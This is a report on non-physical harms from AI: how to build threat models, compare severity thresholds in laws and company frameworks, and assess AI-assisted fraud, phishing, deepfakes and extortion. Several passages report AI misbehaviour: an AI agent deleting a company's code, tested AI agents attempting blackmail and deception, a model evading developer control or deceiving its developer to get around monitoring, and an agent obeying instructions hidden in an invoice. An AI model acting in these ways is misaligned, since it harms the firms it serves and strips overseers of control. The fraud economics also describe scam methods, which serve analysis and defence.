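# Non-physical harms from advanced AI: threat models for money, coalitions, institutions and reputation

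## What counts as non-physical harm, and what a threat model must contain

Non-physical harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is loss of money, cooperation, institutional function or reputation that is not caused by injury or physical destruction. A firm suffers this harm when an employee pays a fraudster who has cloned the director's voice. A court would suffer it if it fell years behind on its cases because software can write a plausible lawsuit in seconds.

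The companies that build the most capable AI systems typically test whether those systems could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and look for signs that people could suddenly lose control of them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats these three dangers as the basis of current capability testing. The harms already reported are rather different. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reported harms and near misses, held more than 1,200 entries by October 2025. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) draws cases from it that include allegedly rigged shop rankings, cancelled visas and wrongly cut home care, as well as car crashes.

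Published lists of harms define "physical" harm differently. *First, Do No Harm* (2023) uses a definition from the privacy group EPIC that covers only bodily injury and death, while *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) also includes damage to physical property. The wider definition is more useful here because it counts a warehouse fire as physical harm, even though the owner's loss is financial.

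Some non-physical harms are easy to observe. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) divides AI harms into tangible ones, which an observer can verify, and intangible ones. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's page on the same distinction lists financial loss as a tangible harm, alongside injury. Bank statements show lost money but mostly miss lost trust, so no single method of measurement will work for all non-physical harm.

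The harm can fall on four targets. Finances are the simplest, since the loss can be measured in money. Public standing is the reputation of a person, group or organisation, and losing it can lead to lost business later. An institution is a body or procedure that receives claims, decides them and is expected to answer for the result, such as a court or a benefits office. A coalition consists of parties who act together only while each expects the others to do their part, such as allied states or creditors who have agreed not to call in a loan. A forged message that convinces one creditor that another is about to call in the loan could end the agreement without taking money from anyone.

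Existing schemes handle coalitions worse than any other target. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out an incident form for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The form has headings for economic, reputational and public-interest harm, but a broken alliance would have to go under "public interest" or "other". *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) covers victims in general better, listing public institutions, companies and whole states alongside living people.

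### Information channels and business channels

An information channel carries claims to people or machines that act on them. News, private messages, search answers and comments to a public body are all information channels. Someone could damage a bank through such a channel by circulating a fake recording of its chief executive admitting to hidden losses, which leads depositors to withdraw their savings.

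A business channel carries binding commercial acts: payments, trades, prices, contracts and hiring. Suppose a company lets an AI agent (an AI system that plans and carries out actions through tools with limited human direction) do its purchasing, and the agent orders ten years' supply of packaging. The company would owe the supplier money even if nobody believed anything false.

The difference changes what an assessor has to find out. The loss from the fake recording depends on how many people hear it, believe it and act on it, and any of them may stop to check. The loss from the packaging order depends on who gave the agent authority to buy, up to what limit, and whether the supplier will take the goods back. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour in AI agents, similarly lists unauthorised transactions under financial harm and spreading damaging content under reputational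 harm.

Some cases use both channels. Hoffmann describes accusations that the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India rigged their search and recommendation systems to favour their own brands. A ranking is a claim to shoppers about what suits them, and it also steers sales away from competitors. Listing every channel on the path is better than arguing about which is the real one.

### The parts of a threat model

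A threat model describes how an actor with a given capability could act on a target through some channel and cause a loss. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary guide to the European Union's AI Act for makers of general-purpose AI models, uses the term "risk modelling" instead, because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Chin also prefers "risk modelling", because a threat model implies a threat actor and some AI risks have no clear one. That objection is fair, but it seems enough to let the actor be a person, an AI agent, or a crowd of users who mean no harm.

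A full threat model has seven parts. The table lists them for a simple case in which a supposed executive tells an employee to make a payment.

| Part | What to state | Forged payment instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who or what starts the events, with what skill, money and time | A few fraudsters who know which employee can release payments |
| Capability | What the AI system does, and how far it improves on older tools | Imitates the executive's voice well enough for one conversation |
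| Channel | The route or routes | A call brings in the false claim (information); a bank transfer takes out the money (business) |
| Target | Whose finances, coalition, institution or standing | The firm's cash |
| Mechanism | Why the claim or act produces the loss | The employee takes a familiar voice as proof of identity and skips the usual check |
| Loss | How much, and who bears it | The sum transferred, plus the cost of the investigation |
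| Chance of recovery | How much can come back, how soon, and through whom | Good if the bank freezes the money in time, poor once the fraudsters have moved it on |

CSET's *Understanding AI Harms* mentions a 2019 scam in which criminals used a deepfake, a synthetic imitation of a real person, to take €220,000 from a British firm. Such tools have since become easier to get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert synthesis of the research, says many tools for making synthetic content are cheap or free, can be used anonymously and require no technical skill (quoted in ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*, 2026).

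Cheaper voice cloning changes the first two rows of the table but not the mechanism. If the firm requires the employee to call the executive back on a known number, and the employee does so, the fraud fails however good the imitation is. An assessor could not work this out from the statement "AI enables voice fraud" alone.

The actor row deserves more detail than it usually gets. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. In the payment case, technical sophistication now matters little compared with knowledge of how the firm approves invoices. The six attributes come from studies of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and none of them quite covers having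 an audience that trusts you, which someone needs to spread a rumour. The Code of Practice is a good example of precision. It defines an outside attacker without state backing as having the equivalent of about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, several months, a budget of up to €1 million, existing attack infrastructure and no prior access to the target.

A threat model needs more than the capability row, because a low capability score does not prove that a system is safe. Laboratories can test capabilities directly, but in her review of incidents, Hoffmann finds that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable the model is. Many of her cases involve modest single-purpose systems. Her data come from press reports and provide little evidence about what the newest agents could do.

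OpenAI requires at least part of this structure. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company adds a capability to its list of tracked dangers only if someone can identify a causal pathway from it to severe harm, and the company sets the threshold for "severe". The same review criticizes OpenAI for having only an internal group approve its threat models. An outsider might question a mechanism that insiders take for granted.

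Assessors often leave out recovery, although a theft is much less serious if the bank can reverse the transfer. Khan and Prithula count reversibility and duration among the attributes that change how serious a harm is, and the Code of Practice lists difficulty of reversal among the features of large-scale risk. Reputation is harder to restore than money because nobody can order the public to trust a slandered charity again, whereas somebody can usually order money returned.

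### Misuse, unsanctioned action and aggregate harm

A firm can lose the same €220,000 in three ways. A fraudster can trick an employee with a cloned voice. The firm's own AI agent can pay an invoice that nobody approved. Or ten thousand customers can each use a chatbot to write a refund claim inflated by €22.

The fraud is misuse, meaning that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The agent's payment is an unsanctioned action, meaning harmful conduct that neither the developer nor the user asked for. The refund claims are aggregate harm, which adds up from many separate uses that may each be minor or lawful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has three roughly parallel but broader categories, which Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026) lists as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions,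 for example, include a chatbot giving a misleading answer, even though no agent has acted.

To establish misuse, an assessor needs evidence of intent and of uplift, which is the increase in an actor's success or reach that AI provides over the tools already available. Evidence of intent usually comes from investigators and court files, but uplift is harder to show. Criminals forged letters from executives long before voice cloning existed, so a rising number of deepfake scams shows that criminals are using the tool more, but not whether they steal more with it. Hoffmann therefore recommends that developers measure how much a model adds to existing ways of doing the same task.

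To assess an unsanctioned action, an assessor needs the agent's instructions, its permissions and a log of what it did. Without them, nobody can tell whether the agent exceeded its orders or followed bad ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions an actual loss, in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code, as well as demonstrations that AI systems are capable of blackmail and deception. A demonstration can show how often a system misbehaves under set conditions, but the assessor must still find out how often those conditions arise at work.

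According to Inside Privacy's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI agents at the time complemented human workers rather than replacing them. Opportunities for misconduct are still likely to grow. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* expects more frequent and more severe incidents as AI systems become more capable, autonomous and widely used.

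Aggregate harm may leave no incident to investigate. Hoffmann concedes that incident databases miss harms that do not occur as discrete events, and *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of 86 academic works, finds that society-wide risks tend to build up gradually and rarely have a single source. The evidence has to be statistical, such as a comparison of refund claims per thousand orders before and after chatbots became common, ideally alongside the same figures for a trade where customers had no use for chatbots. But Hoffmann's test for AI harm requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the damage, and every individual refund claim may fail it even when the total has clearly jumped.

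The categories overlap. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort risks by who or what bears the main responsibility, but they expect most real cases to combine several causes. If an outsider hides instructions in an invoice and the firm's agent obeys them, the case is misuse because the outsider intended the loss, but the assessor will still want the agent's log.

### Borders of the subject

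Cyberattack is a method that can lead to physical or non-physical harm, so the classification of a case depends on the loss it ultimately causes. An intrusion that injures patients by shutting down a hospital's equipment causes physical harm, while one that empties a payroll account causes financial, non-physical harm. Often the break-in is only an early step, as when criminals read an executive's email to forge a more convincing instruction.

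Job losses from automation fall outside the subject, as do drops in AI companies' share prices when investors lose enthusiasm. Both are economic effects of AI, but neither is an attack or a failure through an information or business channel. Other schemes set different boundaries. For example, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2026), a summary of the expert report, gives labour-market risk as its example of a systemic risk.

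Layoffs can look like aggregate harm, since they are many lawful decisions with a large total effect. But an employer who automates a job uses the labour market in the ordinary way, whereas inflated refund claims damage the refund procedure until people can no longer use it to separate good claims from bad. This distinction is thin, and it doesn't depend on size, since mass unemployment could easily cost more than all fraud combined. A fall in share prices comes back into scope if a forged earnings report triggers it.

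The term "systemic risk" causes confusion because it has two meanings. In EU law, it means large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with effects on matters such as public health, security or society as a whole. Bankers use it to mean the risk that connected failures will cause a financial system to collapse, for which "risk to financial stability" is a clearer term.

Physical harm can also follow from non-physical harm. Hoffmann reports an audit of Amazon in which searches on vaccines ranked products with false claims above accurate ones. Suppose such claims discredit a health agency, people ignore its advice, and some of them fall ill. The agency's lost standing is non-physical harm, while the illness is physical harm of what Chin calls the second order, an unintended consequence of a first effect. The illness belongs under its own heading in the assessment so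 that it isn't counted twice. It also needs separate evidence for each step: that people saw the false claims, trusted the agency less as a result, and then skipped the vaccine, and that some became ill who would otherwise have stayed well.

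## Setting a severity threshold in deaths, dollars and unpriced harms

An assessor using a threat model still has to decide how large a loss must be to count as severe. This severity threshold can be a number of deaths, a sum of money or a described state of affairs, and the choice can determine the result of an assessment before any evidence is gathered. Suppose an AI agent, acting on its own, drains $30 billion from accounts at one bank in an afternoon. California law would very probably treat this as catastrophic, but the framework that OpenAI uses for its most serious risks would place it well below severe harm.

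Capability thresholds, unlike severity thresholds, mark how much a model can do, whether or not it has caused any losses. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity because, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

Few companies define severity precisely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them on how well they state the maximum risk they will accept, and every one scored below 25%. Many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The benchmark's criteria also include a probability alongside the severity, but none of the thresholds below includes one.

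### The thresholds and their current texts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address smaller harms. These thresholds may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way, although OpenAI still applied the existing framework to Astra two weeks later.

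OpenAI has a second, much lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. That framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges that its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so the phrase "OpenAI's threshold" is ambiguous unless the document is named.

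The lower figures come from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set the threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amending bill published by the New York State Senate replaces that test with California's definition, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms the new wording and a start date of 1 January 2027.

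xAI has changed its threshold twice. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August of that year, focused on more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and only from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. By December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) was quoting California's definition instead. The version that took effect in June 2026, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), refers to "significance and severity thresholds" without attaching a figure to them.

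The highest death threshold comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts, asking them to rate AI risks on a five-level scale. The scale's top level, "catastrophic", starts at more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

| Source | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | About $100 million |
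| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damages or losses | $20 million |
| California's SB 53 (AGORA) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | $20 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended (New York State Senate) | As in California | As in California | $20 million |
| xAI, August 2025 (superseded) | More than 100 killed | Over $1 billion in damage | $10 million |
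| Saeri and colleagues, top level | More than 1 million killed | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |

### Dollars per death

The last column divides the money by the number of people. Each threshold joins the two with "or", so the result is the amount of money implicitly equated with one casualty. OpenAI's figure is rough because it assumes $200 billion and 2,000 people. "Hundreds of billions" could also mean $900 billion, and "thousands" could mean 9,000, so the ratio could be anywhere from about $22 million to $450 million. OpenAI's main framework and the two state laws count serious injuries the same as deaths, so their ratios are per casualty rather than per death.

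US agencies compare deaths with dollars using the value of a statistical life. Economists derive it from what people will pay, or give up in wages, for a small reduction in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation has used a figure slightly above $13 million in recent years, and other federal agencies use broadly similar figures.

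California's $20 million per death and xAI's old $10 million fall on either side of the $13 million transport figure. OpenAI's main framework requires nearly eight times as much money per death as the transport figure. The survey scale uses far less. At $13 million each, a million deaths would come to $13 trillion, 130 times the financial loss on the same level.

None of these authors endorsed a price per death, so it would be unfair to accuse them of valuing a life at $100,000. They may well have picked round numbers for people and for money separately, and Saeri and colleagues say that the descriptions within a level might not be equivalent.

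But the ratios differ by a factor of 1,000, and that affects which harms look serious. At the transport department's figure, the $30 billion bank theft equals about 2,300 deaths. Under OpenAI's main framework, 2,300 deaths would count as severe harm but the theft would not. On the survey scale, a purely financial loss can share the top level with an event that kills many people.

The survey's ratio of dollars to deaths also changes between levels. The full scale, published by MIT FutureTech, pairs 1 to 99 deaths with $1 million to $100 million at level three, or roughly $1 million per death. At the upper end of level four, it pairs a million deaths with $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. Level five begins at $100 billion, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, including the $30 billion theft, have no level.

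### What California's law counts

SB 53 counts a loss of more than $1 billion only if it arises from a single incident involving a frontier model (one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations). In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

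The single-incident test counts losses towards the threshold only if they arise from one event. Suppose an agent tricks 5,000 firms into paying it $220,000 each, for a total of $1.1 billion. SB 53 does not define "incident", so a lawyer could call this one incident, because one agent ran one campaign, or 5,000 incidents, because each firm made its own payment.

An earlier draft covered campaigns more clearly. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes it as covering a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", with a threshold of more than 100 people. By the time a California State Assembly committee analysed the later bill, "scheme" and "course of conduct" had been removed and the threshold had fallen to 50 people. A court might infer that legislators meant to exclude campaigns. Aggregate harm almost certainly fails the test whether or not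 campaigns count, since no common event links thousands of customers who each inflate a refund claim.

The clause on theft and extortion matters most for financial harm. It includes theft by false pretense, which means lying to get someone to hand over property. Theft normally requires a guilty state of mind, which a court might not find in software, so the test is whether the conduct would have been a crime "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

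The oversight condition narrows the clause a great deal. A gang that clones an executive's voice and directs every call is supervising the model, so the clause probably wouldn't cover even a $2 billion fraud. It could cover the theft if the same gang launches an agent and leaves it to pick victims and collect payments. False rumours that cause a bank run are neither theft nor extortion, whoever spreads them, so they would have to qualify under another part of the definition.

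Whether "property" covers lost money depends on the kind of loss. The text in AGORA defines property as "tangible or intangible", which should include a stolen bank balance, since a balance is legally a claim on the bank. Lost profits are more doubtful, because a shop that misses a month of sales loses income it expected but did not yet own. Reputation might count in part, since California's Business and Professions Code elsewhere classifies a business's goodwill as property.

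California and the New York State Senate text both explicitly exclude a fall in the value of equity from damage to or loss of property. If a forged announcement cut the value of a company's shares by $300 billion, none of that loss would count towards the $1 billion threshold. It could still meet the much higher dollar threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which refers to "economic damage" and has no such exclusion.

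OpenAI applies other filters before it treats a capability as a tracked danger. The resulting harm must be felt immediately or be practically impossible to remedy. It must also be harm that nobody could have caused at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. A wave of fraud that took $300 billion over five years would meet the dollar threshold but could fail both filters, especially if banks could slow it down. The filters therefore have a similar effect to a single-incident test, although the framework doesn't include one.

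SB 53's reporting rules are even more lenient about financial harm. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Loss of control of a model qualifies if it causes a single death or bodily injury. If an escaped model stole $900 million and hurt nobody, the incident would not qualify on that ground. It would also not count as a catastrophic risk that had come true, because the sum is under $1 billion. The developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

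Under the same law's whistleblower provisions, the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts as a critical safety incident if it leads to property loss, whereas the reporting provisions require death or bodily injury.

### Pure economic loss

Courts have long treated financial harm more cautiously than physical harm. In tort law, which lets people sue over wrongs that don't depend on a contract, claimants often cannot recover pure economic loss caused by someone else's carelessness. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to their property.

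In the English case of Spartan Steel v Martin (1973), contractors carelessly cut a power cable and stopped a nearby factory. The court compensated the factory for the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not for the further batches it could have melted during the power cut, because that loss did not result from damage to its own property. In 2019, California's Supreme Court similarly refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak sue in negligence for income they lost as residents moved away.

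Judges worry that liability for lost income would have no limit. A careless act usually injures a limited number of people, but the loss of income can spread to suppliers, their suppliers and every shop where the workers spend their wages. Courts also reason that businesses can insure themselves or share the risk by contract. The objection to limiting liability is that the victims still bear a real loss, and the careless party has less reason to take care.

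The main exception to the rule is deliberate deceit. If a fraudster uses a cloned voice to trick a firm into paying him, the firm can sue him if it can find him. A negligence claim against the company that supplied the voice tool is harder, because the firm's loss is purely financial. Courts may make further exceptions, for instance where the defendant took on a special responsibility towards the claimant. How they will treat AI developers is far from settled.

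Court awards and settlements are therefore a poor measure of how bad a financial harm was, because they tend to understate it compared with physical harm of the same cost. The rule does not directly limit SB 53, which governs how risks are managed and reported rather than who gets compensation. But the statute's phrase "damage to, or loss of, property" closely resembles the distinction in tort law, so a developer's lawyers could argue that lost profits don't count.

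### Harms without a price

A threshold stated only in deaths and dollars misses some harms. If a campaign of forged evidence destroyed public trust in an election without killing anyone or costing much, SB 53's thresholds would not cover it. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation, including efforts to undermine democratic processes, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but it calls its approach exploratory and does not define levels like those it gives for cyberattacks.

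The survey by Saeri and colleagues tries to grade such harms, using a scale adapted from CSET's AI Harm Framework and from work by Simon Mylius. The CSET framework is mainly a test of whether a case counts as AI harm. It requires an entity that suffered or could have suffered harm, and the same direct link to an AI system that Hoffmann requires. The survey scale grades tangible and intangible harms in ten columns, ranging from injury and financial loss to civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. Four of these columns are enough to show the difficulty.

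| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, minor | Injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
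| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Institutions break down, authoritarian takeover | From a breach affecting over 1 million people to a general collapse of privacy |
| 5, catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

One way to test the scale is to ask whether a government would make roughly equal efforts to prevent two harms at the same level. Level two fails this test badly because it includes both election interference and a loss of $10,000, and few governments would hesitate to put preventing election interference first. Level four includes both an authoritarian takeover and a leak of personal data on slightly more than a million people. Companies have survived leaks of that size many times, whereas a country may need decades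 to recover from a takeover.

Saeri and colleagues recognise the problem. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million, and warn that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. They also note that small wording changes could move some risks across the 10% probability line they use to compare results. They say they needed a common scale and used the best one they could find, which seems reasonable for a survey of 24 very different risks but is a weaker reason to reuse the scale for a decision about one of them.

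The scoring rule makes the mismatches matter more. According to MIT FutureTech, experts who saw several types of harm in one risk had to score it at the highest level any of those harms reached. The column with the lowest thresholds therefore determines the score. For example, a fraud might cost $50 million, leak the records of two million people and leave a benefits office unable to tell real claims from false ones. It would score four because of the leak, which would score four on its own.

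Harms to some targets have no obvious place on the scale. It has no column for reputation itself, so an assessor would have to record the slander of a charity under lost donations or malicious content. A broken alliance doesn't fit anywhere unless it leads to another listed harm. Assessors might disagree about whether a court's years-long backlog belongs under civil rights or democratic norms.

An assessor can avoid most of this by describing unpriced harms separately instead of converting them into the levels of another column. The description works better if it rests on facts that other people can check, such as how many people lost the use of an institution, for how long, and what it would take to restore it. For the benefits office, that could mean the share of valid claims that staff refused and the number of months until the error rate returned to normal. These figures don't show whether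 the damage was worse than a $50 million theft. Whoever makes that judgement should give the reasons next to the figures, so that a reader with different priorities can redo the ranking.

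## Fraud, impersonation and extortion

The harm from fraud is easier to grade than the harm from a damaged benefits office, because most of the loss is money. Fraud usually works through both an information channel and a business channel, as the forged payment instruction does. Extortion uses the same channels, but with a threat instead of a lie.

### Where AI helps a fraudster

A fraudster has to find a target, gain the target's trust, obtain a payment and move the money out of reach. AI helps a great deal with the first two steps and much less with the last two.

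*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool the researchers built that searches the web for a named person, writes a profile of them and composes an email tailored to them. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The researchers took about 34 minutes per target to do the same work by hand, while the tool did it for roughly four cents.

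Gaining the victim's trust takes the most labour in romance-baiting scams, in which an operator befriends someone online for weeks and then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 145 insiders from these operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking survivors. In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did nothing but make first contact and keep conversations going, mostly from scripts. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, adjust the tone and draft replies. Nobody described a scam that ran without people, and the main reason was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model.

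These operations hand the victim to a senior specialist to ask for money. Insiders said the job needed improvisation, and a mistake could waste weeks of preparation. AI helps more at this stage if the victim's decision to pay depends on recognising someone, as with the cloned executive's voice.

Fraudsters need bank accounts or cryptocurrency wallets to move the money, and they can't obtain those as cheaply as they can generate text. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes a Missouri home buyer who received forged instructions to wire over $1.3 million. The owner of the receiving account was also a scam victim, who had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank already knew about the account and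 alerted the sending bank, which was able to recall the wire. A better-written email would not have prevented the recall, although AI can forge identity documents for opening new accounts.

### When an attempt pays

A fraud attempt pays if the success rate $p$ times the gain $G$ exceeds the cost $c$:

$$p \times G > c$$

The break-even success rate is therefore $c/G$. If a successful fraud brings in $2,000 and each attempt costs $5, the fraudster breaks even by succeeding once in 400 attempts. If AI cuts the cost per attempt to $0.05, the break-even rate drops to once in 40,000.

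This greatly increases the number of people worth targeting. In a hypothetical city of a million people, 10,000 have a 0.5% chance of falling for the scam and everyone else has a 0.01% chance. At $5 per attempt, only the first group is worth contacting. Contacting them costs $50,000 and brings in $100,000 from 50 victims, while contacting everyone else would cost $4.95 million and bring in $198,000. At $0.05 per attempt, the fraudster can contact the whole city for the same $50,000 and take $298,000 from about 149 victims. The number of targets grows a hundredfold but the number of victims only triples, because the added targets are much harder to fool. The fraudster also no longer needs to know in advance who is easy to fool.

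The calculation assumes that AI does everything up to the payment. If instead 1% of people reply and a human spends $15 worth of time on each reply, the fraudster has to win over 1% of those who reply to break even. That is 0.01% of everyone contacted, or four times the earlier rate. Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, argued in 2012 that some scam emails are so implausible because this puts off sceptics who would waste the fraudster's time. Fraudsters have less reason to put sceptics off if software handles the conversation.

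Heiding and colleagues tried the calculation with more realistic numbers. They assumed that each successful fraud brings in $136 and, in their middle case, that 2.35% of people who click a link lose money. Emails written by human experts and by AI got similar click rates, so both earn about $1.70 per email on average. An expert spends half an hour on each email, which costs about $2.75 at an average Russian wage, more than the email earns. An AI-written email costs about $0.14, including a minute of human time, so it makes a profit.

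They also estimated that building the tool would cost $16,120, which a fraudster would recover after targeting roughly 10,000 people. The weak point is the 2.35%, which comes from ordinary online marketing, where people who click may want to buy something. With the lowest marketing figure, the fraudster would need 54,000 targets to recover the cost. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money, so it probably overstates the profit.

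### Phishing and trust-scam experiments

Heiding and colleagues measured the click rates by randomly dividing 101 people into four groups. The participants, recruited mainly around universities, thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails. The click rates were 12% for adapted spam, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points between the experts and the AI. The comparison was also uneven because the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tool wrote a different one for each person.

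AI-written phishing emails also did about as well as human-written ones in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), which tested emails that seemed to come from inside a large educational organisation. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes what appears to be the same trial as covering 9,000 people, with communications professionals writing the human emails.

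The evidence for text messages is thinner. In the pilot study *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), 25 people judged messages tailored to them. They were willing to click on 28.0% of those written by GPT-4 and 21.3% of those written by humans, but the uncertainty range for the difference included zero, and people who say they would click may not do so. The models tested are old by now, and current ones probably do at least as well. But AI would not have to outperform a skilled writer to make these scams more profitable, since it costs much less.

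Scams that build trust over a long period are harder to study. Gressel and colleagues had 22 people chat on WhatsApp for a week with two partners, both presented as human. One was a person, and the other was an AI agent that made small typing errors, paused before answering and kept summaries of earlier chats. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten participants (46%) complied with the AI's request, compared with about four (18%) for the human's. Participants also reported trusting the AI more.

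This result is striking, but it is far from proof that AI is better than people at scamming. The human partners had six hours of training, whereas real scammers may have months of practice. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, so the difference between the apps could explain part of the gap. Participants had also agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, while many real targets stop replying almost at once. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

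### The Arup video call

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, got a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the firm's CFO in the UK. According to Hong Kong police, the employee suspected phishing. The fraudsters then set up a video conference with deepfakes of the CFO and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million (about US$25 million), and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

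The police account suggests the technology was fairly modest. The fraudsters had apparently prepared the footage in advance from public recordings, and the figures on screen gave orders without really conversing. Arup said nobody had compromised its internal systems, so stronger network security would not have helped.

AI mattered here because the sight of familiar colleagues overcame the employee's suspicion. Cost savings were less important than in mass phishing. Even if each attempt had cost $50,000 to prepare, the fraudsters could have broken even on a $25 million gain by succeeding once in 500 attempts. At that price, they could have hired people to do the research and write the messages. An assessor should therefore look mainly at the success rate when judging large, targeted frauds and at the cost per attempt when judging mass fraud.

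The rest of the scheme was ordinary. The fraudsters still needed five bank accounts and an employee who could release the money. A call to the finance chief on a known number would probably have stopped the fraud before the first transfer.

### Extortion

Extortion doesn't require deception if the secret is real. Ransomware usually locks a victim's files and makes much the same demand of everyone. Willison (2025) quotes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who expects criminals to instead have a language model read every file on a stolen computer and write a blackmail letter tailored to the victim. The letter might threaten to reveal an affair or a false claim on a CV.

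*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) reports a test of this idea on the published emails of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Without human help, a model found compromising material, including an executive's affair with another employee. Reading thousands of messages by hand would cost more than most victims could pay, which used to protect people with dull correspondence and little money. Some of the attacks in the paper were still too expensive to use widely in 2025, but the cost of running models has been falling.

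In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and to work out from their financial records how much to demand, sometimes more than $500,000. This was misuse by a person, unlike the blackmail that AI agents have attempted in tests. The case is good evidence that criminals can use an agent for most of an extortion campaign, but not of how much money victims lose, because victims may not have paid what was demanded and developers can report only the criminals they detect.

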